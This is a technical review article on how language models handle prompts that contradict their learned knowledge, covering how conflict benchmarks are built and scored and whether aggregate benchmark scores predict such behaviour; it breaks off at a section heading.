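# How language models handle context that contradicts what they have learned, and whether benchmark scores predict it

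## What it means for context to contradict what a model has learned

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Training on an enormous body of writing teaches the model to do this and leaves traces of that writing in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. These traces include facts, word meanings, the rules of arithmetic and chess, and the usual solutions to well-known puzzles. The prompt is a second source of information, and may hold a question, some instructions or a long document. The two sources usually agree, but they contradict each other when a document is newer than the training data, when it is wrong or fictional, or when a user wants to work under unusual rules. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict or, more precisely, a context-memory conflict.

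*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model is asked who the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage records the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, so the correct answer is "Germany". The researchers then replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and left the rest of the passage alone. The passage now supports the answer "Taiwan", but the model in the example still answers "Germany". The original passage, which agrees with what the model has learned, is the default condition, and the altered passage, which contradicts it, is the matched counterfactual condition.

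The context is everything in a model's input, including instructions, worked examples and earlier turns of a conversation. Here it consists of the passage and the question. The model's parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what it stored in its weights (also called parameters) during training. A learned regularity is a pattern that usually held in the training text, such as the fact that America fought Germany. It can also be a word's meaning, a rule or the standard solution to a known problem. The model also has a prior, which is its preference among the possible answers before the conflicting passage has any effect. The prior presumably favours Germany very strongly for the First World War question, but it might not favour any particular answer for a question about the commander in a minor medieval siege.

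*That's Deprecated!* (2025), which deals with conflicts in code generation, treats a model's response to a query without context as its parametric knowledge. A context that contradicts this response creates a conflict. Under this definition, the same passage may contradict one model's memory and add new information to another's. The memory also doesn't have to be true. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) mentions the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that final has an outdated champion in its weights, so a prompt with the new result gives it correct context that contradicts what it learned.

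### Facts, rules and familiar problems

Conflicts over facts are the easiest to construct, and a single sentence can be enough. Fouilhé and colleagues write "The capital of Poland is London" in a prompt and then ask about the capital of Poland. How much a contradiction should count depends on the kind of fact. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have a single correct version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on one's viewpoint. A passage that contradicts a static fact is either wrong or fictional. A passage that contradicts a temporal fact may be more recent than what the model learned, and with a disputable fact both sides may be defensible.

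A prompt can also change a rule or the meaning of a word. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function *f<sub>w</sub>* that maps an input *x* to an output *y* under a "world" *w*, the set of conditions that hold while someone does the task. In ordinary arithmetic, *w* includes the assumption that numbers are in base ten, so 25 + 36 = 61. If *w* changes to base nine while *f* and *x* stay the same, the correct output becomes 62, because 5 + 6 is now one nine and two units. The paper's other tasks include a version of Python in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and maps on which "east" no longer points along its usual axis. The researchers call a world counterfactual if it departs from the conditions that most training examples take for granted, and they did not try to find conditions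 absent from the training data. The difficulty for the model is that a procedure that worked in nearly every case in training, rather than a single fact, now goes wrong wherever the changed setting matters.

The contradiction is harder to see in an altered version of a familiar problem than in a base-nine prompt, where the departure from the norm is explicit. In one familiar puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for himself and one of them. The standard solution takes seven crossings. If the boat in the prompt has room for everyone, the answer is one crossing, and a model that writes out the usual seven is reciting the memorised solution to a different problem. To answer correctly, the model has to pick out one changed detail in a text that otherwise matches a pattern it has seen many times.

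How much of model behaviour is recitation remains in dispute. Augenstein points to large drops in accuracy after small changes to the wording of benchmark questions, and goes as far as to call language models excellent at recitation and not at reasoning. That is more than the drops alone can establish, because a model can do worse on an altered question without falling back on the old answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, checked for exactly this. They took questions about real Wikipedia passages, replaced the people, places, numbers and dates with invented ones, and looked at the reasoning questions that models then got wrong. Depending on the model, only 1.0% to 3.2% of those wrong answers matched the answer to the original question. (Their documents were unfamiliar and not disguised copies of a famous puzzle, so the result limits Augenstein's claim without refuting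 it.)

### What conflict is not

The Wikipedia test helps distinguish unfamiliar content from content that contradicts what a model has learned. A passage about an invented space programme is unfamiliar, but it contradicts nothing in the model's memory. The fictitious condition uses passages like this, so it measures the effect of unfamiliarity. All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did significantly worse in this condition, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced names and numbers. The researchers then replaced only some of the names and numbers, which leaves a document that makes false claims about real things. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards one half, then partly recovered as the document became wholly fictitious. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, the wholly fictitious documents should have been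 the hardest. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict, which seems the natural reading, and it means that a test built on half-altered documents measures both effects at once.

The opposite mistake is to see a conflict where the model never stored the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never answered with a memorised author when a prompt attributed a book to somebody else. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models (two older families of open models) also could not name a single author when the prompt contained no contradiction, so they had no stored answer for the context to override. Their results therefore don't show that they attend perfectly to context.

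Irrelevant content differs from contradictory content because it gives the model no reason to change its answer. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, tested both and found that a model can handle one well and the other badly. On science questions that the small model DistilBERT could answer unaided, its score fell from 97.4% to 4.0% when the researchers added distracting strings of words to the passage. Yet DistilBERT was among the best at switching its answer when the passage supported a different one. Shaier and colleagues suggest that such a system attends to everything in the context, useful or not. These small models predate the current generation, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems, but they show why a test of distraction cannot replace a test of conflict.

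When the passage lacks the information needed to answer a question, the model should decline to answer. Tighidet and colleagues included questions that could not be answered from their passages. They found weak evidence that models guess more often when the passage concerns real entities, presumably because they can draw on memory, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Other conflicts do not involve memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies contradictions between passages in the same prompt, which require the model to weigh one document against another.

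### What the model should do

Shaier and colleagues describe what an ideal question-answering system would do with each kind of context. They divide questions into those a given model can answer without a passage (known knowledge) and those it cannot (unknown knowledge).

| Context supplied with the question | Ideal response, known knowledge | Ideal response, unknown knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | True answer | True answer |
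| Original passage plus distracting text | True answer | True answer |
| Passage altered to support another answer | The altered passage's answer | The altered passage's answer |
| Altered passage plus distracting text | The altered passage's answer | The altered passage's answer |
| No passage | True answer | "Unanswerable", or a wrong answer |
| Random, unrelated passage | True answer | Same response as with no passage |

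Shaier and colleagues include the wrong answers in the last column among the ideals because many test formats force a model to answer. In that case they ask only for consistency, meaning that an unrelated passage should not change the model's guess.

The rows with the altered passage are contentious. Shaier and colleagues argue that relevant context should always take priority over memory, because the world changes and a system's knowledge has to change with it. This is sensible for a system that answers questions from a trusted collection of documents, but not as a general rule. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that models should also resist false information that an attacker has planted in a prompt, and a model that followed every document could not do so.

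The correct response to a conflict depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) give an example in *Task Matters*. Suppose a model has learned that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, but a passage in the prompt says a witch's dance party made them. A model asked to extract or summarise the passage should report the dance party, while a model asked to check the passage for errors should rely on what it has learned. A general assistant often cannot tell whether its user wants the document's account or the truth, so it may do best to give both and point out the disagreement. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) makes this last response the standard for all cases. By that standard, a model should recognise that a conflict exists, locate the conflicting piece of information, and give a distinct answer for each side. The models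 tested in the paper were good at recognising conflicts but much weaker at the other two steps.

Sun and colleagues also found that the same model can rely too much on the context under one instruction and too little under another. They told GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, to answer questions purely from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was far-fetched. When told instead to ignore its own knowledge and use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with a far-fetched contradiction than with an agreeing passage, the largest such drop among the six models in the study. A high context-following rate, the share of conflict items on which a model gives the context's answer, is therefore good only when the task calls for following the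 context.

### Broad benchmarks and aggregate scores

Most people who compare models look at scores on broad benchmarks, which are large sets of test items from many fields. The best-known early example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. For years people used a model's MMLU score as shorthand for how capable it was. This was an aggregate score, one number that combines many items or many benchmarks. Newer indices have since replaced it.

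The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, and it can score a language model that has not been tested on all of them. It uses a statistical model that places each language model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so success on hard benchmarks raises a language model's score more than success on easy ones. Epoch AI took this approach from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model in full.

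The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler, a weighted average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 uses nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The mix changes between versions. In June 2026, for instance, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

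Such scores may reveal little about conflict, because most of their items reward agreement with learned regularities. In MMLU, for example, a question on anatomy or contract law comes with no document, and the right option is the one that the training text supports. About a third of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index likewise goes to questions and problems without source material. The remaining 65% covers work inside supplied files, business applications, code repositories and terminals, which no model can do from memory. But a client's spreadsheet is mostly new to the model rather than contrary to what it has learned, and the usual conventions still hold: Python lists start at 0, sums are in base ten, and words have their ordinary meanings. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in documents retrieved from real sources, much rarer than research on artificial examples suggests.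 Items with supplied material do test whether a model reads its context, but they seldom penalise a model that would follow what it has learned even if the context contradicted it. When context and memory support the same answer, the score cannot show which of the two produced it.

### Three questions about prediction

Whether a high aggregate score predicts good behaviour under conflict is an ambiguous question, and each way of reading it needs its own evidence.

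Comparing aggregate scores with accuracy in the counterfactual condition across many models shows whether high scorers get more conflict items right. If they do, the scores would help someone choose a model. The result would be weaker evidence about how models handle conflict specifically, because a model that reads and calculates better will do better on almost any test.

Testing whether high scorers lose less accuracy under conflict requires matched default items as well as altered ones. The measure is the gap, which is accuracy in the default condition minus accuracy in the altered one, in percentage points. Results from Tighidet and colleagues show that the gap can rank models differently from accuracy, although their altered condition is fictitious and not counterfactual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of their nine models on the fictitious documents, at 92.3%, and had a gap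 of 3.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.9% but had a gap of only 1.4 points. The smaller gap does not make Llama the better reader, because it got more of the original questions wrong and so had less accuracy to lose.

The ranking of models can stay the same even when every model does worse under conflict, and the ranking matters most to someone using a leaderboard to pick the best system. In the Tighidet data, the nine models rank in the same order on real and fictitious documents, except that seventh and eighth place swap, even though the gaps between scores on the two kinds of document range from 1.3 to 5.3 points. However, those are two versions of one test, and an aggregate index has less in common with a test of conflict. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) compared the rankings of six leading models on the Artificial Analysis index with their rankings on three tests of "what if"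 reasoning. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94, 0.37 and 0.09 on the three tests. Six models are too few to settle the question, but with correlations this far apart, the answer could depend on which test is used.

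## How conflicting-context tests are built and scored

To test how a model handles conflicting context, researchers have to find out what the model has learned, write a context that contradicts that knowledge, and work out whether an answer came from the context or from what the model had learned. They also have to keep the rest of the prompt the same and make sure the altered item still has a clear answer. A mistake at any of these steps can raise or lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to how it handles conflict.

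### Finding out what the model has learned

The simplest way to check what a model has learned is to ask the question without a document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this with 450 questions from PopQA, which covers facts such as who directed a film. Five models answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek V3) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) correctly. Wrong answers are also usable, because a document can contradict what a model has learned even when what it learned is false.

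A single reply is weak evidence of a stored answer, because the model may have guessed or repeated an answer suggested by the question. Sun and colleagues therefore counted a fact as part of a model's memory only if the model gave the same answer to several differently worded prompts and rejected the competing answer. This filter selects firmly stored facts, so results obtained with it may not apply to weakly stored ones.

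Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage in its prompt. Those answers could have come from either the model's memory or the passage. The researchers had also trained the models on some of the same questions, which is better evidence of memory.

The no-document check can also show how far an existing reading test rewards memory. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the documents from several sets of questions about long texts. GPT-4o gave the exact reference answer to 41% of the questions from HotpotQA, a popular set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The researchers then restored the documents and rewrote the questions so that the old answers should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku gave the old answer to 40% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions, which suggests it relied on memory, though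 misreading the new question would produce the same answer.

### Creating the contradiction

Entity substitution takes the least work of these methods. Longpre and colleagues used it to swap "Germany" for "Taiwan". Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, then replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage. They compared four ways of choosing the replacement. In a passage where Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, they could substitute another person from the same dataset (Mary Quant), a person with a chosen level of fame (John Wayne), something of the wrong type (the United Nations), or another name for the same person (Simon Peter). The last substitution introduces no contradiction, so it shows how much a change of wording alone affects the model.

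Human readers judged 84% of the same-dataset replacements to be grammatical in their passage, compared with 98% of the original answers. When asked to highlight the answer, they picked the intended one 82% of the time for replacements and 91% for originals. A model that misses an item that readers also missed isn't necessarily relying on memory.

Substitution also leaves the rest of the passage describing the original entity. Jeripity Venkata argues that models can detect the mismatch, and that this explains why they resist substituted passages more than fluent passages written to support the new answer. This is plausible, but his experiments used one-sentence contradictions and did not vary how coherent the text was. The argument therefore depends on comparing studies that used different models and questions.

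A language model can write a more coherent contradiction. Fang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answer a reworded question, and used its reasoning to find the parts of the document that contained the evidence. After checking that the model could answer from those parts alone, they generated several rewrites that contradicted the original. They chose the rewrite that most lowered the question's perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model) and took the drop as a sign of strong contradiction. On its face, though, a lower perplexity only shows that the rewrite makes the question more predictable. Models did score lower on these rewrites than on ones built around a random alternative answer, so a benchmark's difficulty depends partly on who or what wrote the contradiction.

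Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn a passage that agreed with the tested model into a far-fetched contradiction, such as the witch's dance party on Phobos. Two models then checked that the new passage still answered the question and was implausible. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o has also learned facts, so the conflict they wanted to study could affect its edits.

Building contexts from templates gives researchers the most control. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses 122 relations from YAGO, a database of facts, such as the relation between a country and its capital. For each relation there are 100 entities, half of them real and half invented, and 600 short contexts that state a fact, state it emphatically ("Definitely, ...") or deny it. The sentences differ only in the parts the researchers chose to vary, so it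 is easy to identify why an answer changed. But few users would supply such sentences as evidence.

Naturally occurring disagreements avoid this artificiality. For their plausible contradictions, Sun and colleagues took questions with at least two acceptable answers, each with its own supporting passage, from two existing datasets, WikiContradict and ConflictQA. The passage that agrees with the model becomes the default and the other becomes the contradiction, so the two can swap roles between models. Both passages are realistic, but they may differ in length, style and strength of evidence, so the comparison is less controlled than one that changes only a single name.

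### Keeping everything else the same

Tests need to keep the amount of evidence constant. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), the model answered from memory less often as it received more passages, so a test with one passage is not comparable to a test with fifty. Repeating a passage within one prompt has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues tested whether models follow a contradictory passage more readily when it explains why it differs from the usual view. Because the explanations made the passages longer, they added a control that repeated the unexplained passage until it was about as long. Repetition increased reliance on the context at least as much as the explanations did, so without the control, the explanations would have looked much more persuasive than they were.

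The real and counterfactual halves of a test also need matching questions. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCA, because its two halves used different passages and different questions. One half could have been harder, which could explain the whole gap between their scores.

Finally, the altered item must still be answerable. For altered documents, Longpre and colleagues tested this with a highlighting exercise, and LastingBench uses an evidence check. For changed rules, Wu and colleagues separately checked that the model had understood the new rule.

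### MemoReason from template to result

Tighidet and colleagues published MemoReason, the benchmark behind the Wikipedia results described earlier, in September 2026. It combines templates with realistic documents. It starts from the introductions of 100 articles on famous topics, ranging from space missions to retail banking. The researchers assumed models had seen these topics in training and did not test each model's memory separately.

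Each document's annotations label every replaceable name, date and number as one of 14 types and link the ones that must change together, such as a country and its adjective. The replacements also follow rules. If a document reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented figures must add up too. Events must stay in order, and numbers must stay within a range around the original to prevent impossible values, such as a lifespan of 800 years. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules, questions and answers. Fifteen people then checked the drafts, which took about two hours per document, and corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs.

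Each document has twelve questions, for a total of 1,200. They ask for stated facts, arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or other kinds of inference. Each of these four types comes in three forms: the answer changes with the replaced entities, the answer stays the same, or the question cannot be answered from the document.

The researchers then generated ten fictitious variants of every document, giving 12,000 altered question-answer pairs. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose invented names, which they checked against Wikipedia and the web, and a mathematical solver to choose numbers that satisfied the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the nine tested models, is from the same family as Opus, which drafted the test. The researchers respond to the concern about possible bias by saying that human review and fixed rules decided which drafts to accept.

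The researchers told all nine models to use only the document and to reply that the answer "cannot be determined" if it wasn't there. They accepted exact matches with the reference answer and used a model to judge the other replies. The model's judgments matched a human's on all 200 sampled replies.

The drop of 6.5 to 8.1 points reported earlier is for reasoning questions whose answers change. Inference questions contributed most, with drops of 7.4 to 15.7 points. The 15.7-point drop cited in the abstract is for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on inference questions only. Scores fell significantly on arithmetic questions for six models, by 4.7 to 7.2 points, and on date questions for five, by 4.4 to 15.6 points. When the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse on reasoning questions, and some did slightly better. This suggests that strange names alone are not the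 main difficulty, although the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

The dip in accuracy when documents mix real and invented facts is much smaller than these drops. Tighidet and colleagues ran seven models on documents with between 10% and 90% of the entities replaced. Six of the seven accuracy curves reached their lowest point between 50% and 80% replacement, then recovered by 0.42 to 0.87 points in the wholly fictitious documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.67% on the real documents to 91.88% at 80% replacement and ended at 92.30%. The seventh model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, levelled off. The researchers did not show that the recoveries are statistically significant, so the dip is only a hint of conflict. Partly altered documents may also be harder to follow simply because they mix real and invented facts.

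### Turning answers into a score

A conflict item has at least three possible outcomes: the model gives the answer in the context, the answer it memorised, or something else. The common measures count these outcomes differently.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gap | accuracy in the default condition − accuracy in the altered condition |
| Context-following rate | answers that match the context ÷ all conflict items |
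| Memorisation ratio | *p<sub>o</sub>* ÷ (*p<sub>o</sub>* + *p<sub>s</sub>*), where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of original answers and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share of substitute answers |
| Error ratio | (1 − accuracy in the altered condition) ÷ (1 − accuracy in the default condition) |
| Shortcut rate | wrong answers in the altered condition that repeat the default answer ÷ all wrong answers in that condition |

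The memorisation ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, excludes every answer that matches neither the original answer nor the substitute. Suppose one model gives the original answer to 20% of items and the substitute to 60%, while another gives the original to 10% and the substitute to 30%. Both have a ratio of 0.25, but the first follows the context twice as often, and the second gives a third answer 60% of the time.

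The context-following rate rises if researchers leave out answers that match neither the context nor what the model learned. In one of Jeripity Venkata's conditions, DeepSeek V3 gave such answers on 25.5% of items, and excluding them would raise its rate by about a third.

The gap has a different weakness, which is that opposite effects can cancel out. Tighidet and colleagues rank models by accuracy on the fictitious documents and report the other measures next to it:

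| Model | Real (%) | Fictitious (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Shortcut rate, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 1.78 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.74 | 1.25 | 2.33 |
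| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 3.19 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 2.53 |

The gaps in this table cover all 1,200 questions, so they are smaller than the drops on reasoning questions. Gemma has the smallest gap, 1.34 points, which includes a drop of 6.5 points on reasoning questions with changed answers and a gain of 2.3 points on reasoning questions that could not be answered from the document.

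The error ratio is the error rate on fictitious documents divided by the error rate on real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 4.33% of the questions wrong on real documents and 7.70% on fictitious ones, a ratio of 1.78, or 78% more errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 21.75% to 23.12%, a ratio of 1.06. By this measure, the change affects Claude far more, although Claude remains much more accurate in both conditions.

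But the ratio is unstable when a model makes few errors. Claude's 4.33% error rate on the real documents amounts to 52 questions. Ten more errors there, with the fictitious score unchanged, would lower the ratio from 1.78 to about 1.49. A change of ten questions is plausible, since one audit of MemoReason before its release found 15 subtly faulty questions, which the team corrected.

The shortcut rate is the most direct test for recitation. The 1.0% to 3.2% reported earlier are shortcut rates for reasoning questions, and Tighidet and colleagues found rates in the same range for four models that saw the real names with only the numbers and dates changed. An appendix shows that these are not quite plain shares of the failures. The researchers computed the rate for each question and averaged over questions, counting a question with no failures as zero. (The main results fit this description.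 Claude failed 41 altered versions of the stated-fact questions and has a rate of 1.0% there, which is less than one answer in 41.)

This averaging can understate recitation in accurate models because they have no failures on many questions. Claude failed 325 of the 3,000 altered reasoning items whose answers change, and given its rate of 2.0%, as many as 60 of those failures could be the old answer. Even then, more than four in five of its failures would be other errors.

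### Measuring how far a context moves the model

All these measures look only at the final answer. Du and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that a model gives to every possible answer. Their persuasion score for a context *c* and a question *q* is

*ψ*(*c*, *q*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) ÷ *p*(*a* | *q*)].

Here *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of answer *a* given this context, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is its probability averaged over all the contexts considered. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is measured in nats and is 0 when the two distributions are the same. If a model on average gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1 as the capital of Poland, and a sentence in the prompt changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9)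 + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.36 nats.

The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over contexts:

*χ*(*q*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*) *ψ*(*c*, *q*) = *H*(*A* | *q*) − *H*(*A* | *C*, *q*).

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the score is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. Each question gets its own score, whereas the memorisation ratio usually summarises a whole test. The score also works with contexts that agree with the model's memory.

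Neither score shows the direction of the change. A context that moves the model to a third answer can score as highly as one whose answer the model adopts. Du and colleagues checked this on Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023. Contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than those whose answer it didn't adopt for 59% of the open questions, but for only 34% of the yes-or-no questions.

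Susceptibility is also only loosely related to the memorisation ratio. It was low when the model almost always kept its original answer, but could be high or low when the model often changed its answer, because a model that was already undecided can switch after a small shift in probability. Du and colleagues approximated each answer by the next word or word fragment that the model would produce, but even this approximation requires probabilities that many commercial services do not provide.

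### Taking the answer out of the context

Removing the answer from a document helps show whether a model was reading the answer there or remembering it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built PFaithBench on this idea in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* and released it in October 2026. Each question comes with two nearly identical contexts, one sufficient to answer it and one missing a key piece of information. The model should answer when given the sufficient context and say "I don't know" when given the other.

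For questions that require several facts, the researchers replaced one of the supporting facts with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model removed the key information or made it vague, and two postgraduate students rejected the failed edits. This left 762 usable questions from one set of 1,000 and 791 from another. The 791 questions have both an original and a counterfactual context, so they also provide a matched test of conflict.

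Zhang and colleagues define over-answering as responding when the context is insufficient, and over-abstention as declining to answer when it is sufficient. Leakage is the share of insufficient contexts for which the model still answers correctly, presumably from memory. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with the sufficient context and declines to answer with the insufficient one.

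Most of the 39 models over-answered more than they over-abstained, every model showed some leakage, and within most model families the larger models leaked more. The pairing also changes which model ranks first. With sufficient contexts alone, Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode had the highest average accuracy, 81.4%, but it abstained in only 43.4% of the cases where it should have, so its strict accuracy was 33.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, also in reasoning mode, answered slightly fewer questions correctly (78.4%) but had the highest strict accuracy, 64.4%.

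The counterfactual contexts were much harder than the original ones. Gemma-4-31B-it, for example, answered 85.5% of the questions correctly with the original context and 42.1% with the counterfactual one. Its abstention rate rose only from 8.9% to 13.3%, so most of the added failures were wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues did not score real-world answers separately from other mistakes, so their results don't show how many of the wrong answers were recitation. They also used a language model to mark the answers, and it might have wrongly rejected some counterfactual answers if it knew the real-world ones.

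### What else can move the score

When a substitute answer is implausible, a model's reasonable rejection of it can look like excessive reliance on what the model has learned. Jeripity Venkata inspected 60 items on which Llama 4 Maverick rejected a contradictory sentence. The model had already known the right answer to most of them, but some of the sentences were absurd. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, though the film-maker had died decades before the television series began in 2008. Choosing a substitute of the same type as the original answer does not prevent such errors, but checking dates would have caught both. Researchers who want to study the effect of implausibility can vary it deliberately, as Sun and colleagues did with their two kinds of contradiction. LastingBench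 illustrates its method by changing "Dubai" to "Mars", and a model that rejects such a passage may still have understood it.

Altered numbers can make the arithmetic harder. MemoReason limits this by keeping the new values close to the old ones and averaging over ten variants. Another check is to look at questions whose answers stay the same. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only the numbers and dates, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points on these questions, a drop that a harder final answer cannot explain. The intermediate steps could still have become harder. To rule that out, researchers would have to match the difficulty of the calculations.

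Ceiling effects hide differences between models. When given a single contradictory sentence and a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, leaving too few cases of resistance to show much about what causes it. Jeripity Venkata then placed each model's own earlier answer in the conversation as a previous turn before presenting the contradiction. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and both models now resisted more when the subject was famous. However, the new prompt also included a statement that a source disagreed, so the earlier turn may not be responsible for the entire change.

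Unclear instructions leave open which source the user wants the model to use. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed it at rates ranging from 6.1% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. A test that gives no such instruction measures a model's default behavior, which is worth knowing but different from its ability to use either source on request. Sun and colleagues varied the strength of their instructions and found that accuracy changed, but the pattern of differences between kinds of context stayed the same. Varying the instructions this way is a good check for any test that depends on a single prompt.

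The last confound is in the grading. Free-text answers are laborious to grade by hand, so researchers often give a language model the reference answer and ask it whether a response matches. If the reference answer is false in the real world, it also contradicts what the judge model has learned. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and human annotators grade 50 responses and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the human annotators and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans.

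In one disagreement, a passage claimed that people can treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer on whether home treatment is possible was "yes". The tested model repeated the passage's remedies, and GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous.

Fifty responses is a small sample, and this example mixes factual disagreement with concern about harm. Sun and colleagues suggest that newer models might be even more biased as judges, but they did not test one in that role. Because of this risk, they converted all their main tests except the one that asks for an extracted sentence to multiple choice, which needs no judge. MemoReason's judge is probably less prone to this bias because its reference answers are wholly invented and so conflict with little that it has learned. Its perfect record on 200 replies is therefore weak evidence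 that a judge would do as well on counterfactual answers about real people and places.

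## When a document contradicts a fact the model knows

Early studies seemed to give different answers about whether models follow a document that contradicts a fact they have memorised. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models often kept the memorised answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that they mostly switched to the document's answer.

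Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. The Natural Questions version still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the test set, and the NewsQA version up to 75%. The Natural Questions version rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and the NewsQA version gave it much less often. Many of the other answers were strange, such as "the oiled bird" when the researchers altered a passage so that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken".

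Xie and colleagues had a language model write a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer. According to Jeripity Venkata, models followed such a passage about 96% of the time when it was the only source in the prompt. When the prompt also contained a passage supporting the memorised answer, the models tended to follow that one instead.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between the two studies to the more coherent writing in the second. But Longpre and colleagues' own experiments suggest another cause in how the models were trained. They trained T5 models on retrieved passages, some of which did not contain the answer. The less relevant these passages were, the more the models later relied on memory, perhaps because they had learned to ignore passages. Training on passages that always contained the answer almost eliminated this reliance. Xie and colleagues tested general-purpose models such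 as ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the two studies differed in their models as well as their texts.

The T5 models were also recalling answers they had seen very recently. In one comparison, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the question-answering training data, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. (Jeripity Venkata sums up the study as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time, but the main text of the original gives no such average.)

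### How wrong the document is, and how sure the model was

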